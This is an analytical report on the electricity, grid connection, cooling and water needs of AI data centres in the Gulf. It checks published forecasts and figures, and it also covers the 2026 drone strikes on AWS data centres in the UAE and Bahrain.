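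While the transformer is on order, builders can prepare the substation and put up the line. In Europe or the United States, the line is often the slowest part because it may cross hundreds of properties whose owners can object. A Gulf government that owns the desert between the power station and the site can settle the route much faster. Finally, crews test the switches that isolate faults, then connect the supply and raise the load in steps.

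Connecting the Riyadh site would take three and a half years, with six months for the study, 30 for the transformer and six for installation and testing. That could fall to about two years if the grid company kept a transformer in stock or the site were next to a substation with spare capacity. Obeid and Abulenein suggest reusing old energy sites, which often already have power lines. They also say that factory-made modules can sometimes cut development of the data centre itself from two years to about one. The opening date would then depend on the grid connection.

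### Two to five years against ten

According to the second report's figures, as given by Al Bayan, the region can connect new data centres to the grid in two to five years, compared with more than ten in some mature markets. The part of this claim about the Gulf is plausible, but two years is shorter than the average wait for a transformer, so that figure can apply only where the equipment or spare capacity already exists.

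The comparison with ten years is weaker because it uses the slowest markets. Khattak puts the American queue at three to six years, more than double what it was in 2005. That overlaps with the range of two to five years, and the typical difference may be only about a year. Even this comparison is rough, because American queue figures often describe power stations waiting to supply the grid rather than data centres waiting to draw from it.

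Knight Frank's forecasts of working capacity give another way to check:

| Market | 2025 | 2027 (forecast) | Added | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 1,195 MW | 3,157 MW | 1,962 MW | 164% |
| Dallas | 1,528 MW | 3,595 MW | 2,067 MW | 135% |
| London | 1,396 MW | 2,429 MW | 1,033 MW | 74% |
| Johor, Malaysia | 872 MW | 1,740 MW | 868 MW | 100% |
| Dublin | 1,266 MW | 1,421 MW | 155 MW | 12% |

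New sites in Dublin seem hardly able to get power. But Dallas, in a mature market, is due to add more capacity in two years than the whole Middle East. A site that opens in London in 2027 may have applied for a grid connection many years ago, and a new applicant could wait much longer, so growth doesn't measure waiting time. Still, developers in America have built very quickly despite the long queues.

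Some American developers avoid the queue for grid connections by generating their own power. The queue may soon get shorter for others, because many applications are speculative. A developer may ask for power in five places and build in one. When Ohio Power began to require financial commitments from large customers, its list of proposed projects fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). BloombergNEF cautions that most of the new connection policies are too recent to judge. If they do shorten the queue, the Gulf's advantage will shrink.

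The Gulf has few finished projects of this size to measure. The best example is Stargate UAE, part of a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi that the UAE and the United States announced in May 2025. Knight Frank expected the first 200 MW, only 4% of the campus's capacity, to go live in 2026. That would be less than 20 months after the announcement, faster than the report's range, though planning probably began earlier. In September, Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reported that state-backed companies had kept building through the war with Iran.

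Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, started in 2025 and aims for 1.9 GW of data centre capacity by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034. According to Werlé and colleagues, its agreements with the chip makers Nvidia and AMD cover up to 500 MW each over five years, together a little over half of the 2030 target. To get from 1.9 GW to 6.6 GW, Humain would have to add almost as much capacity each year as the whole Middle East had in 2025. The company told Al Eqtisadiah that its plan was on schedule.

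MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) describes the region's pipeline in October as "still almost entirely at the design stage". The connection time of two to five years is therefore probably what grid companies promise, or what they have achieved for smaller sites, because too few hyperscale sites have been completed to provide an average.

Investors also want power sooner than the comparison with ten years implies. Werlé and colleagues say investors look for places that can reliably deliver the first megawatt within 12 to 24 months of investment. A two-year connection just meets that standard, but a five-year one doesn't unless the developer applied for power well before the investors arrived. The Gulf is competing for these investors more with Johor and Dallas than with Dublin.

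### The shortage of power stations

A quick connection is of little use if the grid has no electricity to spare. Obeid and Abulenein estimate that the region's installed capacity, the combined maximum output of its power stations, has to grow by 40% by 2030 but is on course to grow by about 15%. They add that this gap does not yet fully include demand from AI.

Data centres are a small part of this problem. If the region had 400 GW today, a round number for illustration, it would be 100 GW short in 2030. Another 5 GW of computing would draw about 6.5 GW with cooling and other overheads. Air conditioning in homes is a much larger load, making up as much as 70% of household electricity use in some of the region's markets, according to Obeid and Abulenein. But data centres can still strain local grids. A 5 GW campus would be an enormous load for Abu Dhabi, and spare power in Oman can't run a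 data centre in Baghdad unless the lines between them can carry it.

The 40% looks high for the Gulf states. MEED's *Data centres to drive Gulf utility investment* (2026) reports that the rating agency Fitch expects their electricity demand to grow by a mid-single-digit percentage in 2027. Growth of 5% a year for four years comes to 22%. The need may be greater in countries such as Iraq, where power cuts are already common. Some of the difference may also come from measuring installed capacity. A solar farm's capacity is its maximum output at midday, so a country that replaces gas with solar needs more capacity to produce the same electricity.

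Governments have little time left to close the gap with gas. Khattak puts the wait for the largest gas turbines at three to five years. One ordered in December 2026 would arrive between late 2029 and late 2031, and the power station would still need testing. Solar farms and batteries take less time to build. Repairing the grid could also help, since the share of electricity lost in power lines in parts of the region is almost twice the world average. A grid that cut its losses from 16% to 8% would deliver nearly 10% more electricity without a new power station.

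Saudi Arabia is targeting 3 GW of data centres by 2030 and 6.9 GW by 2034, according to Al-Kinani (2026) in *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test*. The country may need between 2.5 GW and 5 GW of extra generation by 2030 to supply them. The range is wide because the need depends on how efficient the chips and cooling are, how much of their capacity the sites use and how much spare generating capacity the grid keeps for breakdowns.

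### How much of the pipeline will exist

Knight Frank counts more than 14 GW of data centres announced in the region over 18 months, nearly twelve times the capacity operating in 2025. It describes about 5 GW as realistic demand in its foreword, but as the supply likely to exist before the end of the decade in its chapter on the region. If developers build only 5 GW and customers want 5 GW, there will be no glut, and 9 GW of the announced capacity will not be built. If developers build all 14 GW and customers want only 5 GW, almost two-thirds of it will be empty.

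CairoScene's *Middle East Ranked Cheapest Region to Build Data Centres* reports that building a data centre in the Middle East costs $9.93 per watt on average, the lowest of the regions that the consultancy Turner & Townsend compared. At that price, building 9 GW of data centres that then stood empty would cost about $89 billion.

Forecast spending suggests that most of the 14 GW will not be built soon. Analysys Mason's *Accelerated investment in AI data centres in the GCC region* (2025) predicted $5 billion to $7 billion of investment for 2026. That would pay for 500 MW to 700 MW at Turner & Townsend's price, and less if the sum includes chips. At that rate, 14 GW would take 20 to 28 years. Spending will probably rise as the large campuses move from design to construction, but it would have to rise several times over to build most of the 14 GW soon.

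Forecasts of how much data centre capacity will be built have risen quickly. PwC's *Unlocking the data centre opportunity in the Middle East* (2025) forecast that the region's capacity would grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years. Knight Frank now expects nearly that much by the end of 2027. Khattak reports that Rystad forecasts about 6 GW by 2030, after allowing for projects that fail.

| Forecast | 2025 | Later | Quantity |
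|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, April 2025 | 1 GW | 3.3 GW in five years | Data centre capacity |
| Knight Frank, 2026 | 1.2 GW | 3.2 GW in 2027 | Power for computers at working sites |
| Rystad, 2026 | About 3 GW | About 6 GW in 2030 | Installed capacity, adjusted for risk |

Rystad's starting figure is two and a half times Knight Frank's, so the two firms must count different things. Rystad may include cooling, or halls that are finished but not yet full. Measuring growth within one firm's figures is safer than comparing figures between firms. Rystad's figures double in five years, while Knight Frank's more than double in two.

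The electricity forecasts differ even more. A 2025 International Energy Agency projection, reproduced by Aykut and colleagues, has the Middle East's data centres using about 3 million MWh in 2030, equal to a steady draw of only 340 MW. The projection probably leaves out the Gulf's plans, since the largest announcements came after it. The alternative is that most of the planned capacity will stand idle.

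A planner can lower the risk by building in stages. A campus with permission for 1 GW might start with 200 MW and order the next transformers once customers have signed for most of the first block. The grid company should keep the right to take back power that a developer has reserved but not used. Otherwise, unbuilt projects could reserve so much grid capacity that data centres ready to go ahead can't connect. Israel plans a blunter limit of 200 MW for each new data centre, according to DCD's *Israel to cap capacity of new data centers at 200MW*.

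### Why AI training makes demand swing

Training an AI model means adjusting it repeatedly until it predicts its training data well. Thousands of chips each work on part of the data, then stop to exchange results before the next round. They draw full power while they calculate and much less while they wait. Because they work in step, the whole site's demand can rise and fall within seconds. A fault that halts the training can remove most of the load at once.

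A grid has to produce as much electricity as its customers use at every moment. Most of the Gulf runs on alternating current at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second, and Saudi Arabia uses 60. When demand jumps, the generators slow down slightly and the frequency falls. When demand drops, they speed up. In the first moments the rate of change is approximately:

rate of change = f × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S)

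Here f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the sudden change in demand and S is the total capacity of the running generators. H is their inertia, measured as the number of seconds the energy in their spinning parts could sustain full output.

Suppose a campus suddenly draws 500 MW more from a 50 Hz grid with 20,000 MW of generators running and an inertia of 4 seconds. The frequency falls by about 0.16 Hz in the first second, and other power stations can usually make up the difference. On a grid with only 2,000 MW running, the frequency falls ten times as fast, and within about a second automatic switches would start cutting off neighbourhoods to prevent a general blackout. Solar panels have no spinning parts, so a grid is easier to disturb when it relies on solar power and few turbines are running.

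Obeid and Abulenein warn that sudden spikes in demand can make the grid's frequency unstable and cause very large economic losses, but they don't estimate how likely this is in the Gulf. Much of the region's computing may be steadier than they fear. Werlé and colleagues expect inference, which means running a finished model for users, to take more than 81% of AI's data centre power worldwide by 2030. Its demand varies more smoothly than training's because users act independently. However, training is most likely to happen at the largest campuses, so the swings could be concentrated where they do the most harm.

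### What the remedies cost

A battery can smooth short swings in demand without storing much energy. Covering a 100 MW swing for ten seconds takes about 280 kWh, roughly the battery capacity of four electric cars. The equipment that delivers 100 MW at once costs far more than the storage. Software can also smooth demand by staggering the chips' work or by giving them useless work while they wait, though the second method wastes electricity.

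Running a 200 MW site for four hours takes 800 MWh of batteries. These would cost $120 million at an assumed $150 per kWh, or 6% of the building's cost of roughly $2 billion at Turner & Townsend's price. The batteries could power the site through the worst of a summer evening, when air conditioners are still on and solar output has stopped.

On-site (behind-the-meter) generation protects a site from delays on the public grid. With overheads, the 200 MW site needs about 260 MW of generators, which would cost $390 million at an assumed $1,500 per kilowatt, excluding fuel and spare machines. But large turbines take three to five years to arrive, longer than the connection time the region advertises. Smaller engines arrive sooner but usually burn more fuel per unit of electricity. A site cut off from the grid also has to handle swings in its own demand with far fewer generators than the grid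 has.

BloombergNEF found that on-site gas plants at American data centres emit more per unit of electricity than the grids around them. Owners may keep using the plants after they get a grid connection, since they have already paid for them. Solar power with batteries avoids these emissions. It has been little used in America because it needs a lot of land, which is less of an obstacle in the Gulf.

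Curtailment costs a data centre far less than a delayed opening. In Texas, the grid operator can order large data centres to cut their demand in an emergency. If this happened for 50 hours a year, a site would lose 0.6% of its working time. A 200 MW site that earned $2 billion a year would give up about $11 million, but it would gain $2 billion by opening a year earlier. The arrangement suits the Gulf, where demand peaks in summer and many power stations stand idle in winter. A training run can pause and continue from its last saved state, but a hospital's records or a bank's payments can't wait, so the contract has to specify which computers may stop.

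Rules on who pays for grid upgrades determine who bears the risk that a site never opens, though they don't make the connection cheaper. If a grid company spends $200 million on a substation and line for a site that never opens, and recovers the money from a million households, each household pays $200. Texas requires large users to share the cost of expanding the grid, and Oregon has a separate tariff to keep these costs off household bills, as Aykut and colleagues describe. In the Gulf, where governments hold down many tariffs, taxpayers or the state budget could end up paying without anyone noticing a higher bill.

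Ireland goes further by requiring new data centres to bring their own generation and match 80% of their yearly demand with additional renewable energy, according to BloombergNEF. A site that draws a steady 200 MW would need 1.4 million MWh of renewable energy a year. In a sunny country where solar panels average a quarter of their maximum output, the developer would have to pay for about 640 MW of them. Such a rule would help to close the capacity gap, but some developers would go to a country without one.

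### Placing a real site on the matrix

The Forum and SRMG Think's resource–intelligence matrix, which rates a site on its power supply (energy) and its control of demand (intelligence), brings these choices together. Obeid and Abulenein describe the two extremes, and the mixed cases follow from the definitions:

| | Little control of demand | Good control of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Supply from a mostly fossil-fuelled grid | Exposed to price swings and grid failures | Can cut its load in an emergency, but still exposed to fuel prices |
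| Varied and secure supply | Can survive the loss of one source, but may still disturb the grid | The "sustainable nexus": efficient, flexible and able to sell cuts in demand to the grid |

The 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi scores well for energy. Knight Frank says that nuclear, gas and solar power will supply it, so a rise in the gas price or a cloudy week would affect only part of the supply. Its score for intelligence is harder to judge. A campus built for AI will certainly have plenty of live data, but the score depends mainly on whether the operators will let the grid company reduce the campus's load, and by how much. Without a published commitment to allow this, the campus belongs in the lower left of the table, with a good chance of moving to the right.

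Two analysts could easily disagree about how fast a data centre can be connected, because the published matrix has few thresholds. The main one is a power usage effectiveness (PUE) below 1.3 for the best sites. Obeid and Abulenein write that such sites can cut operating costs by 30–40%, citing international experience. Lowering PUE from 1.6 to 1.3 saves only 19% of the electricity, so the rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper power, lower maintenance or payments for reducing demand. A regulator could make the matrix more useful by asking each applicant how many megawatts it can shed, how quickly and for how long.

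## Working out the needs for cooling and water

The matrix's main threshold, a PUE below 1.3, is largely a test of cooling. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a data centre with 100 MW of computers gives off as much heat as 50,000 room heaters of 2 kilowatts each. Removing it takes electricity, water or both, and two ratios measure how much:

PUE = the site's total electricity ÷ the electricity its computers use

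WUE = litres of water the site uses ÷ kilowatt-hours its computers use

At a PUE of 1.3, the site spends 0.3 kWh on cooling and other overheads for each kWh of computing. WUE is less standardised. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) explains that analysts may count all the water a site takes in or only the water it consumes, excluding what it discharges. Neither version includes the water that power stations use.

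*Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) calculates a site's water use by dividing its total electricity by its PUE, which gives the computers' share, and multiplying that by the WUE. A better PUE can therefore increase water use. A site with a fixed 130 MW connection can run 78 MW of computers at a PUE of 1.67 and 100 MW at 1.3, so it uses 28% more water at the lower PUE if the WUE stays the same.

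### From the chip to the outside air

Masanet describes up to three loops that remove the heat. In the first, air or liquid carries it away from the racks that hold the computers. In the second, water carries it to a chiller, a large refrigerator with an electric compressor. The third releases it outdoors. A site can skip the chiller when the outdoor equipment alone can make the coolant cold enough. Engineers call this free cooling.

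Air can adequately cool ordinary racks, which draw 5 to 10 kilowatts. A rack for training AI draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Informa Connect's *Middle East data centers* (2026), and it is hard to remove that much heat from so small a space with air. AI sites therefore pump liquid through metal plates on the chips. Immersion cooling submerges whole servers in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. With either method, the heat must still be removed from the building, which can use a lot of water.

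An evaporative cooling tower sprays water into moving air. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it, about 0.67 kWh per litre, so removing 1 kWh of heat takes about 1.5 litres. Evaporation leaves salts behind, and the operator has to drain some of the water before they build up:

drained water = evaporated water ÷ (C − 1)

Here C is how many times saltier the tower's water may become than the fresh supply. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) uses a C of 9, which adds 12.5% and brings the total to about 1.7 litres. This is within the range of 1.5 to 2 litres per kWh of cooling that Obeid and Abulenein give for conventional evaporative systems.

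A dry cooler works like a car radiator. Fans blow outside air over pipes full of warm liquid, and no water evaporates. Hybrid systems work the same way for most of the year but spray water in the hottest hours.

"Closed loop" means only that the same liquid keeps circulating. Masanet warns that it does not mean "zero water", because some closed-loop towers spray water on the outside of their pipes to cool them. A closed loop with a dry cooler needs little water after the first filling. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop for 100 MW of computers takes at most about 1.5 million litres. A conventional evaporative system of the same size could use that much in five hours.

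### What desert heat and humidity do

A dry cooler can't make the coolant colder than the air, and in practice it gets within about 5 °C. A cooling tower can cool water below the air temperature, towards the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. The wet-bulb temperature is about 21 °C on a hot afternoon in Riyadh, with air at 45 °C and 10% humidity, and about 30 °C on a humid evening in Abu Dhabi, with air at 36 °C and 65% humidity. A tower in Riyadh can therefore supply colder water, even though the air there is 9 °C hotter.

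| Method | Hot, dry inland air | Hot, humid coastal air |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporative tower | Cools very well but uses the most water | Cools less well, so it needs warmer coolant or a chiller |
| Dry cooler | Struggles on the hottest afternoons | Humidity hardly matters, but nights stay warm |
| Closed-loop liquid or immersion | Can run on warm coolant, so either outdoor unit can work | The same, with less margin for a tower |
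| Seasonal free cooling | Works best on winter nights | Works in winter, but for fewer hours |

Zhang and colleagues modelled liquid cooling in 57 cities. In 56 of them, a cooling tower could work without a chiller for at least 99.5% of the year if the coolant entered the racks at 33 °C. A dry cooler could do the same with coolant at 49 °C. Abu Dhabi was the exception, needing 34 °C with a tower and 50 °C with a dry cooler.

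Chip makers are getting close to those temperatures. Nvidia has indicated that its Rubin chips may accept coolant at 45 °C, which a dry cooler can supply while the air is no warmer than 40 °C. Abu Dhabi gets hotter than that in summer, so a site there would still need chillers or a water spray for some hours. Frore Systems, which makes cooling plates, claims that one of its products works at 53 °C, a temperature dry coolers could supply all year. According to *Data centre water consumption* (Mytton, 2021), chillers in older air-cooled halls typically supply water at 7 to 10 °C, and Gulf weather is almost never cold enough to replace them.

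Warmer coolant makes servers use more electricity, because chips leak more current as they heat up. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a server's power rises by about 0.28% per degree, so going from 30 °C to 50 °C would add about 5 MW to a 100 MW load. PUE counts this increase as computing, so the ratio can improve while the site uses more electricity in total. With a cooling tower, total consumption in the model is lowest at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco. A regulator who looked only at PUE would encourage operators to run the coolant warmer than that.

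### Electricity for 100 MW of computers

Obeid and Abulenein write that cooling takes "up to 40%" of a data centre's electricity. Al Bayan, reporting on the October publication, says it may take more than 40% worldwide. Neither gives a source, but similar figures have circulated for years. The Oxford e-Research Centre's *The true cost of water-guzzling data centres* gives up to 43% for the United States, and *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives up to 45%. Either could be the source of the October wording. But Mytton, who co-wrote the Oxford article, gave a maximum of 30% for some older facilities in his 2021 paper. It is safest to read 40% as the figure for an inefficient site.

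If cooling takes 40% of the electricity and the site has no other overheads, the computers receive 60%. A site with 100 MW of computers would then need 100 ÷ 0.6 = 167 MW, a PUE of about 1.67. At the framework's target of 1.3, it would need 130 MW, or 22% less. *Datacenters in the Desert* (Hassan, ElZeftawy and Mahmoud, 2025) gives a UAE electricity price of 7.7 US cents per kWh. At that price, the improvement would cut the annual electricity bill of $112 million by about $25 million.

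That is again well short of the promised 30–40% cut in operating costs. Even if electricity were the only operating cost, a site would have to lower its PUE to 1.3 from 1.86 to save 30%, or from 2.17 to save 40%. If electricity made up 60% of operating costs, the 22% saving would cut them by 13%. The claim makes more sense for an operator replacing an old building than for a developer with a new campus. Mytton gives a PUE of 1.93 for traditional data centres in 2020, and cutting that to 1.3 saves 33% of the electricity. For an operator waiting years for a larger grid connection, though, the extra computers it could run on its existing one may be worth more than the lower bill.

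### Efficiency figures from the Gulf

Hassan and colleagues, who work in Abu Dhabi, write that extreme heat often pushes air-cooled desert sites above a PUE of 1.8. They put evaporative, immersion and seawater cooling at about 1.3 to 1.5. They also report PUE reductions of more than 0.4 in local deployments and say major regional operators aim for less than 1.5. However, they name no sites, and the operators may miss that target. Their experiment compared the electricity use and emissions of a small language model on one set of hardware, with simulated locations, so it didn't test cooling.

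*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) reports that XDS Datacentres has deployed full immersion cooling in Riyadh and Jeddah that uses no cooling water. To judge the trade-off between water and energy, a planner would also need the sites' PUE over a full summer. Disclosure is often poor elsewhere too. Masanet finds that many large operators don't publish water use, especially for individual data centres. Gulf regulators could require twelve months of metered PUE and WUE from each site before approving its next expansion.

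Until then, models are the best guide. In Zhang and colleagues' model, liquid-cooled sites stay below a PUE of 1.2 in every climate zone, and the best reach 1.07 to 1.08 with current equipment. By that standard, 1.3 is an easy target for a new AI campus. But the model assumes very efficient power equipment and liquid cooling for the whole load, while many racks still cool the parts around the main chips with air.

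| PUE | What it represents | Draw with 100 MW of computers | Compared with 167 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Air-cooled desert site (Hassan and colleagues) | 180 MW | 8% more |
| 1.67 | Cooling takes 40% of electricity | 167 MW | – |
| 1.5 | Upper limit of Gulf operators' targets (Hassan and colleagues) | 150 MW | 10% less |
| 1.3 | The framework's threshold (Obeid and Abulenein) | 130 MW | 22% less |
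| 1.08 | Current liquid cooling at its best (Zhang and colleagues) | 108 MW | 35% less |

### Where the 25.5 million litres come from

Obeid and Abulenein write that a conventional 1 MW facility may consume up to 25.5 million litres of water a year. Mytton, citing an earlier source, gave the same figure in 2021 for traditional evaporative cooling, and the World Economic Forum's *Why circular water solutions are key to sustainable data centres* (2024) repeated it. The figure is therefore at least five years old and isn't specific to the Gulf.

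At full load, 1 MW of computers uses 8.76 million kWh a year, so the figure works out at 2.9 litres per kWh. That is believable for a conventional cooling tower, since *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* gives 1.99 to 4.00 litres per kWh for traditional evaporative systems. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* models a cluster of 1,024 AI chips in the UAE that uses 34.3 million litres a year. Estimating the cluster's electricity use from its emissions gives about 3 litres per kWh.

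Newer sites can use much less water. The feedback-loop review gives a range of 0.09 to 1.80 litres per kWh for hyperscale sites in the United States. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, estimates that a 150 MW hyperscale site could use 120 million gallons a year, or 3 million litres per megawatt. That is less than an eighth of the Forum's figure.

Even older Gulf sites may fall well below 25.5 million litres. The Uptime Institute (2025), which certifies data centres, says older facilities often use a lot of water, except in arid climates. Many of the Gulf's existing sites probably save water by using more electricity. The figures of 40% for cooling and 25.5 million litres are both high, and few buildings are likely to reach both.

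Obeid and Abulenein compare the 25.5 million litres with the daily needs of 300,000 people. The arithmetic is right, at 85 litres each, but it sets a year of cooling beside a single day of drinking and washing. Over a full year, the same water would supply only about 820 people. Baringa's *How water resilience will shape the future of data centers* makes the comparison properly. It has a 100 MW evaporative site using 2.5 billion litres a year, enough for more than 80,000 people, or about 800 per megawatt. If people used 500 litres a day, as they might in a rich Gulf city, the number would be lower still:

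| | 1 MW of computers | 1 GW of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Water per year | 25.5 million litres | 25.5 billion litres |
| Water per day | 70,000 litres | 70 million litres |
| People with the same yearly use, at 85 litres a day | 820 | 820,000 |
| People with the same yearly use, at 500 litres a day | 140 | 140,000 |
| Average power to desalinate the water | 9–12 kW | 9–12 MW |

Informa Connect repeats a forecast that data centres in the Gulf states will need 426 billion litres of water a year by 2030. At the same rate of 25.5 million litres per megawatt, that would take almost 17 GW of computers, nearly three times the capacity that Rystad forecasts for the Middle East. The water forecast may also count water used at power stations, which Informa Connect puts at roughly 60% of a data centre's footprint. The other 40% would be 170 billion litres, or the use of just under 7 GW. Even this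 is more than the 140 billion litres that data centres worldwide consumed on site in 2023, according to an International Energy Agency estimate in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*. To use 170 billion litres, the Gulf would have to build quickly and choose the most water-intensive kind of cooling almost everywhere.

### Desalination and the price of saving water

Gulf cities get much of their drinking water from the sea. Obeid and Abulenein put the electricity for desalination at about 3 to 4 kWh per cubic metre (1,000 litres). If a 1 GW site used 25.5 million cubic metres a year, desalinating that water would take 77 million to 102 million kWh. That is equal to about 1% of the electricity the computers use, and a slightly smaller percentage of the site's total.

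*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* describes a feedback loop in which more computing requires more cooling water, which requires more desalination, which requires more energy. The loop is real but very weak, since the first round adds only 1% to energy use and later rounds add almost nothing. The electricity used for desalination is therefore not a good reason to reject evaporative cooling.

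The 1% excludes building the plant and its pipes, pumping the water inland and returning brine to the sea. It also doesn't measure how much the power and water systems depend on each other. A power failure can stop a desalination plant, and a data centre with evaporative cooling may then have to shut down when its tanks run dry, even if its own electricity is back. Obeid and Abulenein are right that governments should plan energy and water together, but this dependence is a better reason to do so than the amount of electricity used.

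Dry cooling can use far more electricity than desalinating the water a cooling tower needs. Suppose a conventional site can run at a PUE of 1.3 with a tower that uses 2 litres per kWh of computing, or at 1.5 with a dry cooler. Desalinating the 2 litres takes at most 0.008 kWh, while the dry cooler needs an extra 0.2 kWh, at least 25 times as much. For 100 MW of computers, the tower would use 4.8 million litres of water a day, and the dry cooler would need 20 MW of additional power.

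*Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) argues that dry cooling moves water use to the power station instead of eliminating it. At Mytton's US average of 1.25 litres per kWh for thermal power stations, generating the extra 0.2 kWh would use 0.25 litres, so the region would still save 1.75 of the 2 litres. Gas plants with dry cooling use almost no water, and stations on the Gulf coast can use seawater for cooling. Most of the saving in fresh water is therefore real, but dry cooling also raises fuel costs and emissions.

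Evidence from other hot places supports the trade-off between energy and water use and suggests ways to reduce it. According to the feedback-loop review, measurements in Phoenix, Arizona, show that water-cooled chillers use less energy and more water than air-cooled ones. A hybrid system that the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory tested for 24 months cut on-site WUE from 1.27 to 0.70 without using more energy. In California, a switch to dry cooling saved 12.9 million litres of water a month and raised total costs by only 0.7%.

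For new AI sites, warm coolant could remove much of the trade-off between saving water and saving energy. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, dry cooling had a lower PUE than evaporative cooling in 76% of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature. Evaporative cooling kept its advantage up to higher coolant temperatures in dry regions than in humid ones, so Riyadh has more reason to use water for cooling than Singapore does, even though water is scarcer in Riyadh.

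Informa Connect cites figures showing that liquid cooling cuts direct water use by 90–98%. Savings that large require a dry cooler to release the heat outdoors. With cooling towers, the liquid-cooled sites in the model still use between 0.38 and 2.63 litres per kWh, with the highest values in hot, dry climates. A planning authority should therefore ask how a liquid-cooled site releases its heat.

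### Farms, cities and the local pipe

Data centres use little water compared with farms. Agriculture accounts for about 70% of freshwater withdrawals worldwide, according to BSI (2025), the British standards body. In Texas, which is also hot and has many data centres, the Bureau of Economic Geology estimates that data centres account for about 0.4% of the state's water use, including the water for their electricity. If a hectare of irrigated fodder in the desert takes 15,000 cubic metres of water a year, a 1 GW site with conventional cooling towers uses as much water as 17 square kilometres of fodder. Governments that want to save groundwater should therefore look first at farming.

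The same site would add proportionally more to a city's water demand. Three million people using 500 litres each a day need 1.5 billion litres, and the site would add almost 5%. In smaller places the share can be far higher. Zhang and colleagues cite Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, which consumed 29% of the city's water in 2021. Water saved on a farm 300 km away doesn't help a city unless a pipeline connects them.

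A water utility has to size its plants and pipes for the hottest days. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) describes a request for 6 million gallons (23 million litres) of water a day for a proposed data centre in Newton County, Georgia. That might be enough to exhaust the county's surplus, and a representative of the water authority said it didn't have the water.

A good yearly WUE can hide this problem. Suppose a hybrid site with 100 MW of computers sprays water for only 1,000 hours a year, at 2 litres per kWh. Its average WUE is an excellent 0.23, but during a heatwave it may spray around the clock and take 4.8 million litres a day, when household use also peaks. Spraying also reduces demand on the grid at these times, since evaporative cooling commonly cuts peak summer cooling power by 25–35% compared with dry cooling, according to the feedback-loop review. Masanet suggests tanks of water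 or chilled water to cover the peaks. One day's supply for this site would fill about two Olympic swimming pools, a modest amount of storage for a $1 billion campus. A permit could then limit the site's maximum daily water use as well as its yearly average.

Cooling data centers with treated wastewater would reduce their demand for drinking water. Higgins (2026), in *A Guide to Responsible Water Use in Data Centers*, says that the operator Equinix uses reclaimed and desalinated water as alternatives to drinking water. Mytton reports that Amazon uses recycled water for evaporative cooling in Virginia and Oregon. But another operator, Digital Realty, faced delays in Los Angeles because the recycled water needed a new pipeline, and in 2019 it still took 57% of its water from drinking supplies. These American cases show that cooling with recycled water works, though a Gulf city may have less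 to spare if it already uses its treated wastewater on parks and roadside trees.

If each resident produces 200 litres of sewage a day, a 1 GW site with conventional towers needs the treated output of 350,000 people. Operators also have to drain the tower water sooner if the supply is saltier. If the cycles of concentration (C) fall from 9 to 3, the volume drained rises from 12.5% to 50% of the volume evaporated, and the site needs a third more water for the same cooling.

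Seawater is another option on the coast. Google has used it to cool a data centre in Hamina, Finland, since 2011, with heat exchangers that keep the salt water separate from the fresh. The Gulf is much warmer, with summer surface temperatures in the mid-30s. That is too warm for a hall that needs chilled water at 10 °C, but cool enough for chips that can run with coolant at 45 °C. The operator would have to keep salt and marine growth out of the equipment and limit the heat returned to an already hot sea.

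## Weighing war damage, chip supply and financing

Even with enough power and water, a data centre can fail if war damages it, the US government refuses to license its chips, or its customers pay too little to cover its cost. Al Bayan's account of the two reports covers energy, water and regulation but not attacks or chips. Obeid and Abulenein also left out both subjects in May 2026, two months after Iranian drones damaged three data centres in the Gulf. They expect efficient sites to have better access to capital, but they don't discuss who will rent the computers.

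### The strikes of March 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. The next day, "objects" hit a UAE data centre belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* reported at the time that about 60 services had failed. AWS first blamed drones in a statement on 2 March, quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. It said drones had directly struck two of its sites in the UAE, and a site in Bahrain had been damaged by a nearby strike.

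*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) describes structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes, citing Amazon's support for the US military. The Gulf relies on American companies for its chips and many of its customers, so the sites most useful to the region's plans may also be the most likely targets.

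AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, separated so that a fire or power cut in one should leave the others running. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and damaged one in Bahrain, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Customers lost access to rented computers (EC2), file storage (S3), databases (DynamoDB and RDS) and Lambda, which runs small programs on demand.

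Using multiple zones protects well against accidents because accidents in different zones are mostly unrelated. If each of two zones fails 0.1% of the time, chance alone puts both out of action for about 30 seconds a year. But an enemy can hit both on the same day, and only a copy of the data far away protects against that. With a 2% chance each year of an attack that closes both for six months, the expected downtime is about 88 hours a year, or 10,000 times the downtime from accidents.

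The damage got worse after the first week. A second zone in Bahrain failed on 23 March, according to *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), an incident log from Alkira, a networking company that uses AWS. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that at the end of April AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected repairs to take several more months. Cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

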